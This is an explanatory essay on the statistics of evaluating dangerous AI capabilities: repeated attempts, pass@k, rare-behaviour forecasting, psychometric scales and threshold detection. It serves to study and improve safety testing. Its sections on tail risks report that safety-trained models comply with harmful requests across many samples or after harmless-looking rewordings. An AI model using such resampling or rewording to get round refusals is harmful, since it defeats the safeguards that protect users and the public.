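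Inflated scores are easier to correct than deflated ones, because a tester can read the record of a success and discard it if the model cheated. When a model fails, the tester can only find out whether a better setup would have led to success by building that setup and running the test again. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability should therefore put most of its effort into the tasks the model failed.

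## Detecting a capability that shows in few attempts

Some failures need no better setup, only another try. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so the same model with the same tools may fail a task 99 times and solve it on the hundredth. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts reveal the ability with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

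| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% | 95% |

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs about 3/p attempts.

### What a run of failures rules out

Testers often have to work in the other direction. All n attempts have failed, and they want to know how large p could still be. The usual answer is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

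95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n.

If a system fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. After 100 failures, the limit is about 3%. After 10 failures, it is about 26%, and the rule's estimate of 30% is slightly too high because there are so few attempts.

The rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that the attempts are independent, and that the grader never misses a success. If the grader misses half of the successes, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also applies only to the prompts, tools and budget that the testers used.

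Even when all of this holds, the bound may not be reassuring, because attackers can try more often than testers. After 300 failures p could still be 1%, which would give an attacker who made 300 attempts a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that an attacker with B attempts has at most a 1% chance of success, testers need about 300 × B runs, all failing. For 1,000 attempts that means 300,000 runs, which would cost $3 million at about $10 each, the price of AISI's large hacking runs.

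### More tasks or more attempts

The value of p varies between tasks. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) more realistically assumes that each question has its own success rate and that attempts at the same question are independent given that rate.

GPT-5's success rate varied widely among tasks near its time horizon. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate was 50%. With six attempts at each task, it would then solve about 66% of the tasks at least once, since extra attempts help only on the mixed third. Assuming a 50% chance on every attempt at every task would give an estimate of 98%.

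A model that never completes a task in testing may still be able to do it. METR normally gives an agent six runs at each task, and a model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each run will fail all six more than half the time.

With a budget of 60 attempts, a developer could try 10 tasks six times each or 60 tasks once. If the model can reliably do one task in ten and none of the others, the first plan finds a success 65% of the time and the second 99.8%. If the model instead has a 10% chance on every task, both plans find one 99.8% of the time. Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more randomly chosen tasks never lowers the chance of a success, because

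average of (1 − p)^k ≥ (1 − average p)^k,

where the left side is the chance that k attempts at one random task all fail, and the right side is the chance that single attempts at k random tasks all fail.

However, new tasks take more work than reruns, and sometimes only one target matters. A developer worried about a particular kind of power-grid software learns more from 60 attempts on that software than from one attempt on each of 60 unrelated programs.

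The same arithmetic applies to rare failures. A METR researcher estimated in January 2026 that measuring a model's 99% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 99% of the time, would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The rule of three gives the same number for a 1% bound. Faulty tasks would have to make up much less than 1% of the total. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would be measured as zero.

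### Pass@k

AI researchers usually report repeated attempts as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a test. The obvious way to estimate it is to put the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, but this gives too low an answer on average. The standard estimator, which came with the HumanEval programming test, avoids that bias. For a task with c successes in n attempts, it is

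pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, pass@5 is 45%, while the obvious method gives 41%.

This estimator can't go beyond the data, because k can't exceed n. A developer who has run 20 attempts and wants pass@1,000 must assume something about how success rates vary between tasks. That assumption can matter more than the average rate. Both models below succeed in 10% of single attempts:

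| Attempts per task | Same 10% chance on every task | Most tasks very hard, a few easy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 53% |

The last column uses a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9. Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) fit a beta distribution to the counts of successes and failures. They also give more attempts to the problems with the fewest successes, since hard problems determine pass@k when k is large. They compared forecasts with records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. Their method's forecasts were closest to the recorded results. The common method of extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart sometimes predicted success rates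 above 100%.

A beta curve can still mislead because it treats every task as solvable. Its forecast always climbs towards 100% with more attempts, even if a third of the tasks are impossible for the model. Kazdan and colleagues also assume that each attempt starts fresh, so their method doesn't cover an agent that learns from its earlier failures, as a persistent attacker's agent would.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

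A model may answer billions of queries after release, far more than any developer can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure how close each test query comes to producing an unwanted behaviour. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the share of the model's answers to it that show the behaviour. Jones and colleagues convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that

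score of the riskiest query in n ≈ u + v × ln n.

The method fits the line's parameters, u and v, to the ten riskiest test queries, then extends the line to larger numbers of queries. If the riskiest query in 100 produces the behaviour 0.1% of the time and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 1% of the time, the line predicts about 5% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of the tests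 also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be calculated without sampling any answers. Jones and colleagues assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, but an attacker who adapts to the model's refusals will send different ones.

Another approach makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. In importance sampling, the tester draws from an altered source that produces the event more often, and weights each success by

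probability under the real source / probability under the altered source.

If the alteration makes an outcome 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a success.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular next token. The models had one to four layers, which is tiny by current standards, and the tokens had true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the true probabilities and limited each method to 65,536. Importance sampling outperformed methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both outperformed plain sampling.

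Later work showed that, for the rarest tokens, the search for suitable inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for this using the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods without that adjustment and found that the best one depended on how bad each kind of error was. Their own method often scored best when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad. When underestimates were much worse, an older method that tended to overestimate could score best. Similarly, a school that worries more about missing gifted students than about wrongly identifying others is better off with a lower cutoff.

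In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models with safety training. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. Another AI model judged the answers, which could inflate the 74% figure. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model always refused.

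Angell and colleagues sampled from a less safe version of each model and reweighted the results, which let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With plain sampling, an answer that rare would appear in only about 5% of batches that size. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly change the estimate. For one request to the model Phi-4, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised it from about one in a million to 19%. Many refusals to one wording are therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse another.

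### Rare behaviour and rare ability

The models in these experiments could write harmful answers, but their safety training made them unlikely to. A tester can weaken the refusals, watch the behaviour appear and calculate how rare it was before. But a model that breaks into a network once in a thousand tries fails when one of many steps goes wrong, and no simple adjustment makes all the steps go right. Each attempt may also take hours, while an answer to a single request takes seconds.

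Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, studied two methods that Google DeepMind researchers had proposed for measuring abilities that an agent rarely shows. The milestone method splits a task into steps, starts the agent at each step and multiplies the success rates. If the agent succeeds at each of four steps 10% of the time, its estimated success rate on the whole task is one in 10,000. A tester could get that estimate from a few hundred short runs instead of some 30,000 full ones. In the other method, a human expert guides the agent, and the tester lowers the estimate to account for the help. The milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks, and the expert method underestimated it on every task and by a larger amount.

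Multiplying the success rates of a task's steps underestimates how often an agent finishes the task when the steps tend to succeed or fail together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which one hidden factor decides every step. For example, an agent might pick the right overall plan in 10% of its runs, completing both steps of the task in those runs and failing both in the rest. Each step has a 10% success rate, so multiplying gives 1%, but the agent finishes the task 10% of the time.

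Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also reanalysed a Google DeepMind test in which two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They asked how many more attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If every failure sent the agent back to the start, the limit was at least 169 attempts, with 97.5% confidence. If the agent kept its progress after a failure, the limit was 10. An agent that can save its files is closer to the second case. Both limits assume that no hidden factor links the attempts, which the researchers couldn't check from the test.

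### A child's best score and a model's best attempt

A school that lets children retake an IQ test and keeps the highest score rewards luck, because each score is a noisy estimate of ability and the highest is the one with the luckiest error. On a test with a reliability of 0.90, a child with a true score of 125 has about a 15% chance of reaching 130 at one sitting. Over five sittings, the chance that the best score reaches 130 is 55%, even without any benefit from practice, while the chance that the average reaches 130 is only about 1%.

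Counting an AI system's best attempt is reasonable when luck alone could not produce a success. A working break-in, for example, directly demonstrates the ability to break in. On a multiple-choice test, however, the best of many attempts is no evidence of ability, because a model that guesses at random among four options will hit the right answer at least once in 20 tries on 99.7% of the questions.

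The person using the model must also be able to recognise a success. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any answer is right, even if the user couldn't tell which one. Attackers can see whether they have got into a computer, so 999 failures waste little more than time and computing power. A novice with 1,000 laboratory protocols, one of which works, can't easily tell which, and testing each might take weeks. For that novice, the model's success rate on a single attempt is a better guide to the danger than its best attempt.

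Some successes are easier to check than others, even in one field. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify on a weaker version of the scheme, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtle speed-up. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem correctly expresses the claimed result.

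### One success is enough

The Jacobian conjecture was a famous open problem. It proposed that a polynomial map must have an inverse that is also polynomial if its Jacobian determinant, which describes how the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he found it using Anthropic's model Fable 5.

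Checking the counterexample takes far less skill than finding it, because one only has to calculate the determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with proof-checking software in an entry dated the day of the announcement. So lenient grading doesn't explain the success, and the model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had published.

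This attempt showed that the model could contribute to a discovery of that kind, no matter how many earlier attempts had failed. It didn't show how often the model succeeds. If Anthropic's staff had tried a thousand open problems and announced the only one that worked, the counterexample would be just as valid, but nobody should expect the model to solve the next problem too. The attempt also doesn't show what the model can do alone, since the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

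Researchers found a more dangerous ability in the same way. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies test for this ability before release so that defenders have time to act. They had already told the US government, and The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid. A fluke is less likely because the companies made their discoveries separately, although similar models may have produced similar ideas.

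The companies are withholding their methods and exact timelines, so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries took ten attempts or ten thousand, or how much the researchers helped. Anyone estimating how soon a less well-funded group could repeat the discoveries needs that information, but a developer can decide whether to restrict such a model without it, because the ability has already produced a real result.

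## Whether models of human ability fit AI systems

One success can prove an ability without a statistical model. But a tester needs a model to estimate an ability from many scores or to predict what a test-taker will do outside the test, and psychologists designed the usual ones for people. Those models assume that test-takers come from a known population, that one main ability drives their scores, that items hard for one group are also hard for others, and that a test-taker's answers are unrelated apart from the effect of that ability.

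### Which population?

A test publisher can say that an IQ of 130 puts a child in roughly the top 2% because a representative sample of children took the test first. A bad sample would make that figure wrong, but it is well understood that a good one would include children of the right age from every kind of home and school.

Nobody has defined a representative sample of AI models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which derive from a few base models. Such relatives tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent test-takers a sample like this is worth:

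n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of test-takers, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation within a family. If the 4,500 models belonged to 45 families of 100, with a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 89 unrelated models.

There are far fewer leading AI models than human test-takers, and each model builds on the last. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adds that test designers write questions with current models in mind, and developers then optimise new models for those tests. A percentile therefore means little, because whether a model is in the top 1% depends on how many minor variants the tester counts. A danger threshold is absolute, so it avoids this problem.

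### How general AI ability is

Pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in others. To measure how strong this tendency is, psychologists calculate the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. In people it typically explains 40% to 60%. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, its share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Five tests that all correlate at 0.5 give 60%, and even five unrelated tests give 20%.

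AI systems usually produce a larger share. Krakauer analysed 19 models with complete results on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, and cites a 2024 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to 156 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* included only tests created since 2023.

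| Analysis | AI systems | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores | tests created since 2023 | about 50% |

Part of the 90% comes from pooling old and new models. To remove the time trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and analysed only the deviations from it. The figure fell to 77%, which means that a model that scores well for its release date on one test tends to do so on the others.

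Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in public leaderboard results was largely a stand-in for a model's number of parameters. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, and those capabilities affect scores, with some measurement error. It fitted better than ordinary factor models and predicted scores on left-out tests better than a method based on scaling laws. But developers of leading closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't make the same correction for those models.

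Krakauer also argues that AI systems are becoming more specialised. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The 64% figure comes from only four models, and four models with unrelated scores would give about 60% on average. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change.

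Krakauer also found that, after he subtracted the first component from the five-test data, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. The subtraction itself is a simpler explanation for this than specialisation. When five tests count about equally in the component, subtracting it makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The differences between pairs of tests are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated (0.59), while school arithmetic and graduate-level science were negatively correlated (−0.80).

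Epoch AI found a possible second dimension in its larger dataset, although it was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it did well at operating computers and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Anthropic's Claude models, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

A strong first component in benchmark scores can arise because one underlying ability improves everything, or because developers work separately on every skill their customers want. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. But a dangerous skill that no customer asks for would improve along with everything else only if there is one underlying ability. If developers work on each skill separately, it might lag far behind the general score, or exceed it if a developer trained the model on something closely related.

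Such gaps can exist even when the general factor is strong. If the factor explains 75% of the variance in a skill, the standard deviation of that skill among models with the same general score is still √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5 of the standard deviation among all models. That is a large difference when the data cover several years of progress.

### When items change places

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each result, whatever group they belong to:

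P(result | ability, group) = P(result | ability).

A test item shows differential item functioning when equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, if a mathematics problem depends on how baseball teams score runs, a child who has never seen the game will do worse on it than an equally able child who plays every weekend, because the item partly measures knowledge of baseball.

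The Rasch model, a version of item response theory in which all items discriminate equally, gives a simple check. For an easier item with difficulty b₁ and a harder one with difficulty b₂,

P(only the easier item right) / P(only the harder item right) = e^(b₂ − b₁).

The test-taker's ability cancels out. If the items are two units apart in difficulty, 88% of people who get exactly one of them right should get the easier one, whether they are schoolchildren or professors. If only half of the AI systems that get exactly one right get that item, the two items are equally hard for AI systems, and no choice of ability scores will make one scale fit both people and AI systems.

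The tasks that are hardest for people are often not the hardest for AI systems. Many systems answer graduate-level science questions better than most people can, yet fail visual puzzles that most people find trivial. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some of METR's easiest tasks but solved most of the day-long ones at least some of the time. Rerunning an easy task helps explain why a model failed it. A model that fails once in ten runs is making occasional mistakes, while one that fails every time probably lacks some skill the task needs.

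This weakens the case for screening with easy tasks such as beginners' hacking exercises, because that screening works only if the exercises are easier for the model. A developer can check whether they are by giving the same exercises to models that have already succeeded at the harder task.

The order of item difficulty also differs between AI systems. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) predicted each model's score on each test from a single measure of its capability. Several Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software bugs and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's page on Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads its capability tracking, gives a more recent example. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on general capability but trailed it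 by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

A total score can therefore rank models in the wrong order for a particular danger. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, the general-knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If a test contained only those questions, a model that was 10 points better than another at law and 30 points worse at chemistry would score 4 points higher overall, but someone worried about chemical weapons would want the model that is better at chemistry to rank higher.

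Personality tests provide the clearest failures of invariance. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews research in which models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite, though the usual reliability statistic could still look acceptable. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four models simulated people from demographic descriptions and filled in a 44-item questionnaire. Between any two of the models, 16 to 22 items differed significantly in how strongly they reflected the trait they were meant to measure. These findings are weaker evidence about ability tests, where answers are right or wrong and a model gains nothing by agreeing with everything.

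### Answers that are not independent

Item response models assume that, among test-takers of equal ability, success on one item doesn't make success on another more likely. Questions about the same reading passage break this assumption.

AI benchmarks can overlap in the same way. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor in leaderboard results but had to add links between particular tests. Two sets of mathematics items were more closely related than the general factor could explain. A common-sense test and a test of resistance to popular falsehoods were negatively related after controlling for that factor. A scale that ignores such links counts mathematics twice and understates its margins of error.

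### Linking tests that different models took

A school can compare a nine-year-old's score with an eleven-year-old's, even though they took different tests, if enough children took both tests or the tests share some items. This is called linking. AI researchers can link benchmarks using the scores of models tested on both.

Suppose all tests have the same slope, and set the difficulty of test 1 at 0. Model A scores 50% on test 1, so its ability is also 0. Model B scores 95% on test 1, which puts its ability at 2.9. B scores 27% on test 2, so that test's difficulty must be one unit above B's ability, at 3.9. Model C takes only test 2 and scores 73%, which puts its ability at 4.9. A and C are on the same scale although they have no test in common.

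The chain also passes on errors. If B's real success rate on test 1 is 98% instead of 95%, then B, test 2 and C all move up by about one unit. A small error near the ceiling of an old test can shift the estimates for every later model. More overlap reduces this risk because the link then depends on more than one score.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method on a large scale. Ho and colleagues write the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

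1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. It is the two-parameter item-response formula with a whole benchmark in place of an item. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which means that about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the current totals at 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

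The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in the public index. These choices are as harmless as choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit. Using a single number for capability is a stronger assumption, which Ho and colleagues made for simplicity, knowing it was false. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. It also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity score draws on many tests outside the general index.

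### Uncertainty at the top of the index

Like a school test, the index is imprecise near its ceiling. New, harder benchmarks should help, but at first nearly every model does badly on them. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's version of the index, most benchmarks were below Claude Mythos Preview's level, which made its score more uncertain.

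In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a statistical model that combines test scores with prior assumptions to give better-justified uncertainty estimates (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Perfect scores remain a problem. On a test with a slope of 1, a score of 99% puts an AI system 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above, and 100% puts it infinitely far above. A statistician can replace 100% with a slightly lower number, but the choice of number is arbitrary. Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the new index.

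A week after the change, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That is 8 points above GPT-6 Astra's score in September, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. But Epoch AI published the two scores under different methods, so some of the gap may not be a gain in ability.

### Equal steps or only an order

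Epoch AI calls its scale linear and says that, in theory, a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The benchmark scores can't establish this. Suppose every slope is 1, and define new numbers u = e^C for models and v = e^D for benchmarks. Then

1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D))) = u / (u + v).

The two versions predict identical scores, but four successive models with capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the first scale have capabilities of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20 on the second. Progress is steady on the first scale and accelerates on the second, and only the order of the models is the same on both.

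The textbook chapter *Models*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, offers a partial reply. The Rasch model requires ability and difficulty to combine in the same way for every AI model and every item. If they did, one step in ability would multiply the odds of success by the same amount on every item. Psychologists struggle to test this because a child answers each item only once or twice, but a developer can run an AI model on the same item a thousand times and measure its chance of success directly. *Models* cautions that other curves may also fit and that ability may have several dimensions. Even if the Rasch model fit perfectly, equal steps in the odds of solving test items need not mean equal increases in the harm an AI model could do.

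This objection most affects claims about the speed of progress. A sudden change in slope would still appear after any smooth change of scale, but a gradual curve might disappear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four measures had become two to three times as fast among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The fourth measure, based on machine learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no such acceleration. The speed-up may therefore be limited to the kinds of work that developers trained for, although the fourth measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

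A ranking of models can still guide the choice of safeguards. If a new model ranks above one that has already shown a dangerous ability, a cautious developer can give it the same safeguards, whatever the size of the gap. But the ranking has to be based on tasks close to the dangerous ability, because the order can change with the tasks. Astra and Fable 5.1, for example, swapped places between the general and software scores.

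### Should anyone give human tests to AI systems?

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop testing AI systems with tests designed for people. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the arm has no pulse. They argue that test items calibrated on people may relate to ability differently in a machine, and that the trait being tested, such as human intelligence or personality, may not exist in a machine in the same form.

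They also argue that many such studies were almost bound to find that models resemble people. Average human scores on personality scales are close to the midpoint, so a model that gives the same answer to every question can end up near the average human score once the reversed items are scored.

The harm comes from assuming that an exam predicts an AI system's behaviour as well as it predicts a person's. Lawyers who pass the bar exam seldom invent court cases, so a client can reasonably take a pass as a sign of basic competence. Sühr and colleagues worry that reports of AI systems passing the exam encourage the same trust, and they mention three lawyers whom an American judge sanctioned for citing cases that AI had made up.

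Defenders of psychometric methods can accept all this and still use the mathematics. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls its analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive. Factor analysis identifies patterns in scores, whatever produced them. The standard error of a score on 40 independent tasks is the same whether a child or a program does them. On this view, a test has to predict something useful, but the test-taker need not resemble a person.

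The Epoch index has had some success in predicting METR time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that have METR time horizons, then tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks that had enough data. For GPT-5, the formula gives about 3 hours, while METR's figure was 2 hours 17 minutes. But Epoch AI notes that pooling models from different years raises correlations, so the 85% is weak evidence of how well the index separates two current models. Kearns's predictions for left-out tests instead check whether the estimated capabilities carry over to new tasks.

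Neither side thinks a high score is enough. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably across related tasks when the models learned from the same data. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a different way of evaluating AI, warns that anyone who relies on an aggregate score assumes the test conditions match the conditions of use. That assumption is doubtful for a general-purpose model.

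The argument from prediction is the stronger one, but it requires the developer to justify each use of a test. Before running a new model on a simulated network attack, a developer could publish the success rate that its benchmark scores imply. If the prediction is 20% and the model succeeds 70% of the time, the scale has missed something that matters for that danger. Several accurate predictions would justify relying on the scale for similar attacks, but not for biology, where the developer would have to make and test new predictions.

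## Deciding whether a danger threshold has been crossed

A developer whose tests predict real attacks well still has to decide what to do with the results. It needs to rule out a dangerous capability before releasing a model with ordinary safeguards, but it may want to show that the capability is present to justify stricter ones. A test that is useful for one of these purposes can be useless for the other.

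### Ruling out and showing presence

A test result is informative if dangerous and harmless models would get it at very different rates. Let p be the probability before the test that the model has the capability, a the chance that a model with the capability would get this result, and b the chance that a model without it would. Bayes' theorem gives

probability after the test = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

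The table applies this to some invented tests, with p at 50%:

| Test | Score | Chance if dangerous (a) | Chance if harmless (b) | Probability of danger after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | perfect | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Hard, good elicitation | low | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| Hard, good elicitation | high | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| Hard, poor elicitation | low | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Hard, poor elicitation | high | 50% | 10% | 83% |

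Nearly every model gets a perfect score on the easy test, so a perfect score is not evidence that a model has the dangerous capability or that it lacks it. A low score on the hard test comes close to ruling the capability out, but only if the testers elicited the model's best performance. With poor elicitation, half of the dangerous models also score low. A high score on the hard test is equally strong evidence of the capability whether elicitation was good or poor.

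The hard test should be about as hard as the dangerous task and no harder, because a model that can't break into a large bank may still be able to break into a small hospital.

The 5% is the least reliable number in the table. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance. A developer can only estimate this figure, for instance by counting how often outsiders later succeeded where its own testers had failed.

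Ruling out a capability in future models also requires assuming that an easier ability, called a precursor, will appear first. Developers test for the precursor and, if they don't find it, allow training to continue for a while. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two abilities may be smaller than expected. A single improvement could even produce both, in which case a developer would find neither ability in one test and both in the next.

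### How late a test notices a crossing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled this delay. Their model places all danger on one scale and uses four quantities:

- yₜ, the true level of danger that AI systems have reached at time t
- ŷ, the highest level that any test has detected so far, which serves as the estimate
- y*, the threshold
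- r(y), the rate at which the tests detect danger around level y, which they call test sensitivity

The estimate can be as low as ŷ only if every test between ŷ and the true level misses. The probability of that is

P(estimate ≤ ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from ŷ to yₜ.

If the detection rate is a constant k, the estimate falls short of the true level by about 1/k on average, and the chance that the tests have noticed the crossing is

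1 − e^(−k(yₜ − y*)).

In the worked case, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the true level rises by one at each time step. The table uses values of k that reproduce the published results:

| Detection rate | Crossing never noticed | Average delay when noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | under 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | 0.5 steps |
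| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 steps |

In the last two rows, the developer has run out of tests for the higher levels. The average delay in the last row is shorter than in the second only because tests that would have caught the crossing late now miss it altogether. A developer who looked only at past delays would think its tests had improved.

In the model, the detection rate at a given level rises roughly in proportion to spending on tests for that level. Suppose a developer can afford five units of detection above the threshold. The chance of never noticing the crossing is then e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, however the developer divides them. But the average delay is 0.2 steps if the developer spends everything between levels 5 and 6, about 1 step if it spreads the money evenly up to level 10, and 4.2 steps if it spends everything between levels 9 and 10.

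Tests just above the threshold detect a crossing soonest. But Bova and colleagues advise against putting all testing resources there, because a developer with no tests at lower levels can't tell that its models are approaching the threshold and may have no safeguards ready when they cross it. They also simulate a company that pays for good tests early and then cuts back under competitive pressure. Its estimates improve at first, but its models eventually become too capable for the early tests to measure. The shortfall in its estimates then jumps just past the threshold, and the company will probably never notice the crossing.

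The model puts all dangers on one scale, although an AI system can be strong in hacking and weak in biology. It also assumes that there are no false alarms and that a test, once passed, stays passed. Its most important limitation is that nobody has measured r(y) for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues concluded that they could not derive the rates from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. The model is therefore useful for reasoning about where to add tests, but the delays it calculates should not be treated as forecasts.

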